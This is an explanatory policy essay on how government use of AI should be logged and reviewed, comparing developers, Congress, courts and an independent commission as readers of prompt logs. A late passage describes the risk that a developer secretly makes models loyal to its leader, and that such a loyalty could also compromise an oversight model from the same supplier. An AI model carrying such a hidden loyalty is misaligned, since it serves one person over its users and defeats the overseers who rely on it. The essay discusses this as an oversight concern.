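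To enforce a rule on how people use an AI system, somebody has to see how they use it. If Nixon's counsel had typed his list into a model, no official like Walters would have known about it, and the log might have been the only evidence. Forethought therefore wants agencies to log their AI use comprehensively and treat the logs as federal records. It also wants automatic flags sent to congressional committees or a body like the surveillance court.

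The prediction about staff is still mostly a prediction. In the classified uses that Amodei listed in February, such as intelligence analysis and operational planning, a model can help people without replacing them. But some of the danger doesn't depend on advanced AI. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a comparison of AI systems under different political regimes, found that merged databases, gaps in oversight and heavy reliance on automation can support authoritarian practices under any of these regimes, even when the AI is not very accurate.

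Human staff were never a dependable check either. From 1956 to 1971, many FBI agents carried out COINTELPRO, a secret programme to disrupt political groups. In 1964 the bureau sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he understood as urging him to kill himself. AI might leave better evidence than such a programme did. A spoken order to a subordinate leaves no log, but Forethought points out that AI systems create records automatically and often write out their reasoning, which other AI systems can then check.

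### What a reader needs

A log deters people only if they expect someone to look at it. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow over two decades, searched the bureau's case files for his name to find out whether his colleagues suspected him. The FBI did not routinely review such searches, and he kept making them.

When reviews happen, they can work well against misuse by one person. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general described to Senator Charles Grassley a dozen cases of deliberate misuse of surveillance systems since 2003. In one, a member of the military searched for six of his former girlfriend's email addresses on his first day with access. An audit caught it within days, and he lost rank and pay. His case closely resembles that of an intelligence analyst who looks up her former husband. Catching him required no outside reader, because nobody above him had a reason to protect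 him.

An outside reader adds more when the director orders the profile. But a director has lawyers and time, and can make a request look proper. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, built a formal model of this problem. He imagines a government that sets up a careful review process for its AI and then loses power to a successor with worse intentions. The successor can abuse power openly, by plainly breaking the rules, or can look for actions that pass every check while defeating the purpose of the rules. If F₀ is the chance that open abuse succeeds and *p* is the chance that lawful-looking abuse succeeds, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is:

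F = F₀ + (1 − F₀) × *p*

Records and review reduce F₀. Standard approval criteria tend to increase *p*, because insiders can reword a request until it passes and then use the same wording elsewhere. In the basic version of the model, the expected number of workable loopholes grows with the scale of AI use times the degree of standardisation. *p* is about 10% if insiders would find 0.1 loopholes on average, and 63% if they would find one.

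The effect of reform can therefore reverse, as in this example with invented numbers:

| Stage of reform | Open abuse succeeds | Lawful-looking abuse succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few records or rules | 20% | 5% | 24% |
| Good records and regular review | 5% | 10% | 14.5% |
| Detailed standard criteria as well | 4% | 20% | 23.2% |

Peterson does not estimate these chances from data, and the reversal can disappear if clearer rules shrink the legal grey area quickly enough. His result is still a useful warning, but it is not an argument against outside reading, because in the model, records that overseers can check always reduce the risk or leave it unchanged. The harm comes from criteria that insiders can learn. An agency that heeded this warning would let the reviewer see every request, but would not tell the person who typed it which phrase had triggered a flag.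 Random samples would also help, since nobody can learn how to avoid being selected.

The reader must also be able to act on what she finds. A FedScoop commentary argues that human involvement can become a compliance exercise unless someone has the authority to challenge, override or suspend a system. Most bodies that now have access to classified records can only report their findings or recommend changes.

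### When review comes too late

In the mid-1970s, a Senate committee exposed the full extent of COINTELPRO, the FBI's covert program against domestic political groups. The committee's work led to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, but the exposure came years after the death of Martin Luther King Jr., one of the program's targets.

A coup would leave far less time for review. South Korea's parliament voted to end martial law about two and a half hours after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared it. A reviewer who read the army's AI logs every month would have learned what happened long after the point when commanders' refusals mattered. Monthly review is better suited to slow abuses, such as selective prosecution, where stopping the programme in its third month would protect people it had not yet reached.

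O'Keefe concludes that approval in advance matters at least as much as later review. Under his proposal, Congress would ban AI by default in "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigations, domestic intelligence and the use of troops at home. Before a system could be used in one of these cases, the president would have to send Congress a description of the model, its safeguards, its users and its test results, and Congress would have to pass a law approving that deployment. Narrow AI systems and testing would have standing approval. Officials who deliberately broke the ban, and companies that knowingly helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

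This would also give the log's readers more power. Congress could require detailed reporting and make an approval expire after a year or two. A committee that found abuse, or that the agency had stopped keeping records, could refuse to renew the approval.

One objection is that Congress is slow and divided, and might block systems the country needs. O'Keefe finds this concern reasonable, but thinks that transforming the executive branch without stronger oversight would be disastrous. He points out that early Congresses set the exact number of troops and their daily rations. This precedent supports Congress's authority, but it doesn't show that Congress could keep up with developers, who now release new models every few months. To address this, he proposes letting Congress approve some kinds of update in advance. The president could also veto the original ban.

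### A log of doubts

The same records can help a leader who wants obedient staff. Suppose an army officer receives an order to clear a crowd of protesters and asks a model on a Secret network whether the order is lawful. If her commander can read her prompt, he can replace her with someone less likely to question the order, even though she hasn't refused it.

Comprehensive logging could therefore weaken the human check it is meant to replace. Legal protection for whistleblowers would not help the officer much, because she has made no report and her commander could give another reason for moving her.

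An agency could reduce this danger by limiting who inside it can read the text of prompts. If it logged managers' access, an outside reader could check the managers too. The officer is better off if outsiders can read the logs and commanders need a stated reason to read them than if the commander is the only reader.

### Spies, delay and candour

A collection of classified prompts would be a very valuable target for a foreign intelligence service. Like documents, analysts' questions reveal what their government knows, but they also reveal what it doesn't know. If an analyst asks whether a country has a second site for enriching uranium, a spy who reads her prompt learns that her government knows about the first site but hasn't confirmed a second.

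Governments have lost comparable collections before. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people, and officials linked the theft to China. In 2024 the FBI said that Chinese hackers had broken into telephone companies and copied some information that US law enforcement had sought under court orders. The second theft is especially relevant because the hackers exploited access that the companies had arranged for legitimate investigators. Every additional reader is also another person whom a foreign service could recruit. Even counterintelligence staff have spied for foreign governments, as Robert Hanssen did at the FBI.

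The objection is strongest against a new central archive that combines every agency's prompts. It is much weaker against cleared reviewers who read a sample on the agency's own premises, since the log is already stored and at risk there. In a large-scale precedent, Senate intelligence committee staff began in 2009 to review CIA records about its detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. They read more than six million pages in a secure building that the CIA provided, and the committee published a summary of its findings in 2014.

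Two problems arose in that inquiry that any future outside reader should expect. The CIA's inspector general found that agency employees had improperly searched computer files that the Senate staff were using. The staff took a copy of part of an internal CIA review to a safe in the Senate, although the agency objected. Reading records on the premises limits the spread of secrets, but either side may still distrust the other enough to break the arrangement.

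Delaying outside review is another partial answer. Reading the records of a raid six months afterward would endanger it less than reading them the night before, though some secrets, such as an informant's identity, stay dangerous for decades. The agency would also have to keep the text until reviewers could read it.

Military officers might object more to the loss of time and candour. A commander under attack cannot wait for a committee to approve each request, but review after the event would avoid most of that delay. O'Keefe's plan falls between the two, because Congress would approve a system once and officials could then use it freely within its limits. Forethought admits that some of its proposed rules may slow the adoption of AI, and takes this drawback seriously because a democracy must also survive foreign competition.

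Candour is harder to protect, because planners need to ask ugly questions, such as how an enemy might massacre civilians or how many casualties an operation would cause, and a hostile politician could quote one prompt to make an honest planner look monstrous. Officials who expect that may ask fewer questions and plan worse. Nobody has measured this effect for AI, though the FBI's experience with searches of intercepted messages suggests that heavy auditing can discourage proper use as well as abuse. Reviewers could limit the damage by focusing on requests about people in their own country, hearing the official's explanation, and publishing findings instead of prompts.

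### Who should judge military use?

The public fight over Anthropic was largely about whether a company should have any say in how the military uses its product. Leamer (2026), in an opinion piece, noted that radar, jet engines and GPS all came without a corporate veto. He argued that elected leaders, unlike contractors, answer to voters for the use of force. Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, likewise wrote in a statement quoted in *Anthropic and the DoW* that technology deep inside the military must be under the "exclusive control" of elected and appointed leaders.

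Wildeford recalls in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic* that in 2018 Google pulled out of a project to analyse drone footage after thousands of its employees protested. Analysts lost tools they had been promised, and some programmes had to start again. A company that reads the military's prompts would have many more occasions to object.

The argument is persuasive against a corporate veto, and Anthropic accepts much of it. Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, though he defended two exceptions. The courts have not given vendors a supervisory role either. When Judge Lin (2026) suspended the ban on Anthropic in March, she left the department free to switch suppliers lawfully, and MeriTalk reported that her August ruling did the same. A company can refuse to sell on the government's terms, but that doesn't entitle it to inspect the government's work.

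The same argument is no reason to exclude Congress, whose members are also elected. Leamer wanted the debate held in Congress, as well as in the executive branch and in public. The director who orders a profile of a journalist is not elected, and voters can punish the president for it only if they find out. Reading a log is also a much smaller power than vetoing an operation, since a reviewer who reads the log a month later has not stopped the operation.

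### Companies and governments as holders of power

A developer that could read every record would know which wars its customers were planning, which officials were worried, and which rivals an agency was investigating. It could use that knowledge in contract talks, or just let officials know it had it. Wiblin summarises an argument by the technology writer Ben Thompson that if AI is as powerful as Amodei says, any company that builds it is building a power base that could rival the US military.

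*AI-Enabled Coups* also warns of danger from companies, particularly the risk that a project's leader secretly makes models loyal to himself. Outside readers of government logs would struggle to discover this because a hidden loyalty might not show in any prompt, so someone also has to audit the developer's training and internal use.

The two dangers differ in practice because a government already has soldiers, police, prosecutors and the power to classify the evidence, while a company has none of these and faces competitors, regulators and courts that can open its files. The government can also threaten the company. According to Amodei, the Pentagon said it might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to force Anthropic to remove its safeguards. For now, the government therefore has the larger gap in outside review, although the difference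 would narrow if one company's models were far ahead of everyone else's.

Cooperation between them could guard against abuse less well than rivalry would. OpenAI said in March that the department planned a working group of leaders from AI developers, cloud providers and its own policy and operational staff. The group may well improve safeguards, but its members would all have commercial or institutional reasons to keep an embarrassing misuse quiet. OpenAI did not mention any legislators or judges in its description of the group.

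### Four possible readers

| Reader | What it would add | What it would risk |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knowledge of how the model fails, and of misuse patterns seen elsewhere | Private leverage over the state, and silence to protect a contract |
| Congress | An electoral mandate, control of money, and a rival party with a motive to look | Leaks for political gain, and little interest when one party controls both branches |
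| Court | Orders that officials must obey, from judges whom the president cannot dismiss | Dependence on the government's account of the facts, and caution about security claims |
| Independent commission | Full-time cleared specialists who learn what normal use looks like | Loss of independence through appointments, dismissals or closeness to the agencies |

The developer is the weakest choice as a general reader of the records because its customer can replace it. *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (Schneier on Security, 2026) notes that the Pentagon already runs dozens of freely downloadable models, which an official could use to avoid a developer's monitoring. Forethought also considers companies badly placed to police governments.

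Judges give the executive considerable but not unlimited latitude on security. Judge Lin said the government is owed deference on weighty security issues, but still ruled against it (MLex, *Trump administration actions against Anthropic 'illegal and baseless,' US judge rules*, 2026). A court is most useful once someone else has found a violation, because it can order an agency to stop.

Congress has the most legitimate claim to read the records but the least capacity to do so. O'Keefe proposes a new congressional office with cleared staff and secure computers for examining classified systems. It would have separate majority and minority teams, so that the president's party could not end an inquiry alone. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes the necessary investment as modest. The office would need good AI to search tens of millions of prompts. In an interview with Qureshi,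 Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, recommended that several branches of government have the best systems. The overseers' model should come from a different supplier than the agency's, because a developer with a secret loyalty could otherwise compromise both.

A commission could review the records more consistently than politicians do. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes independent oversight bodies with subpoena power that could audit and sanction those who run AI, so a commission might examine developers as well as agencies. Such a body can easily stop working, as the American privacy board did when the president removed members and it lost its quorum. Norway avoids this weakness by having parliament choose the members.

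Under the most sensible division of work, a commission that the executive cannot dismiss would read the records regularly, a court could halt a programme, and a congressional committee would be entitled to the findings. Developers could receive reports of model errors with the names and places removed, so that their engineers could fix faults without learning whom the agency was watching.
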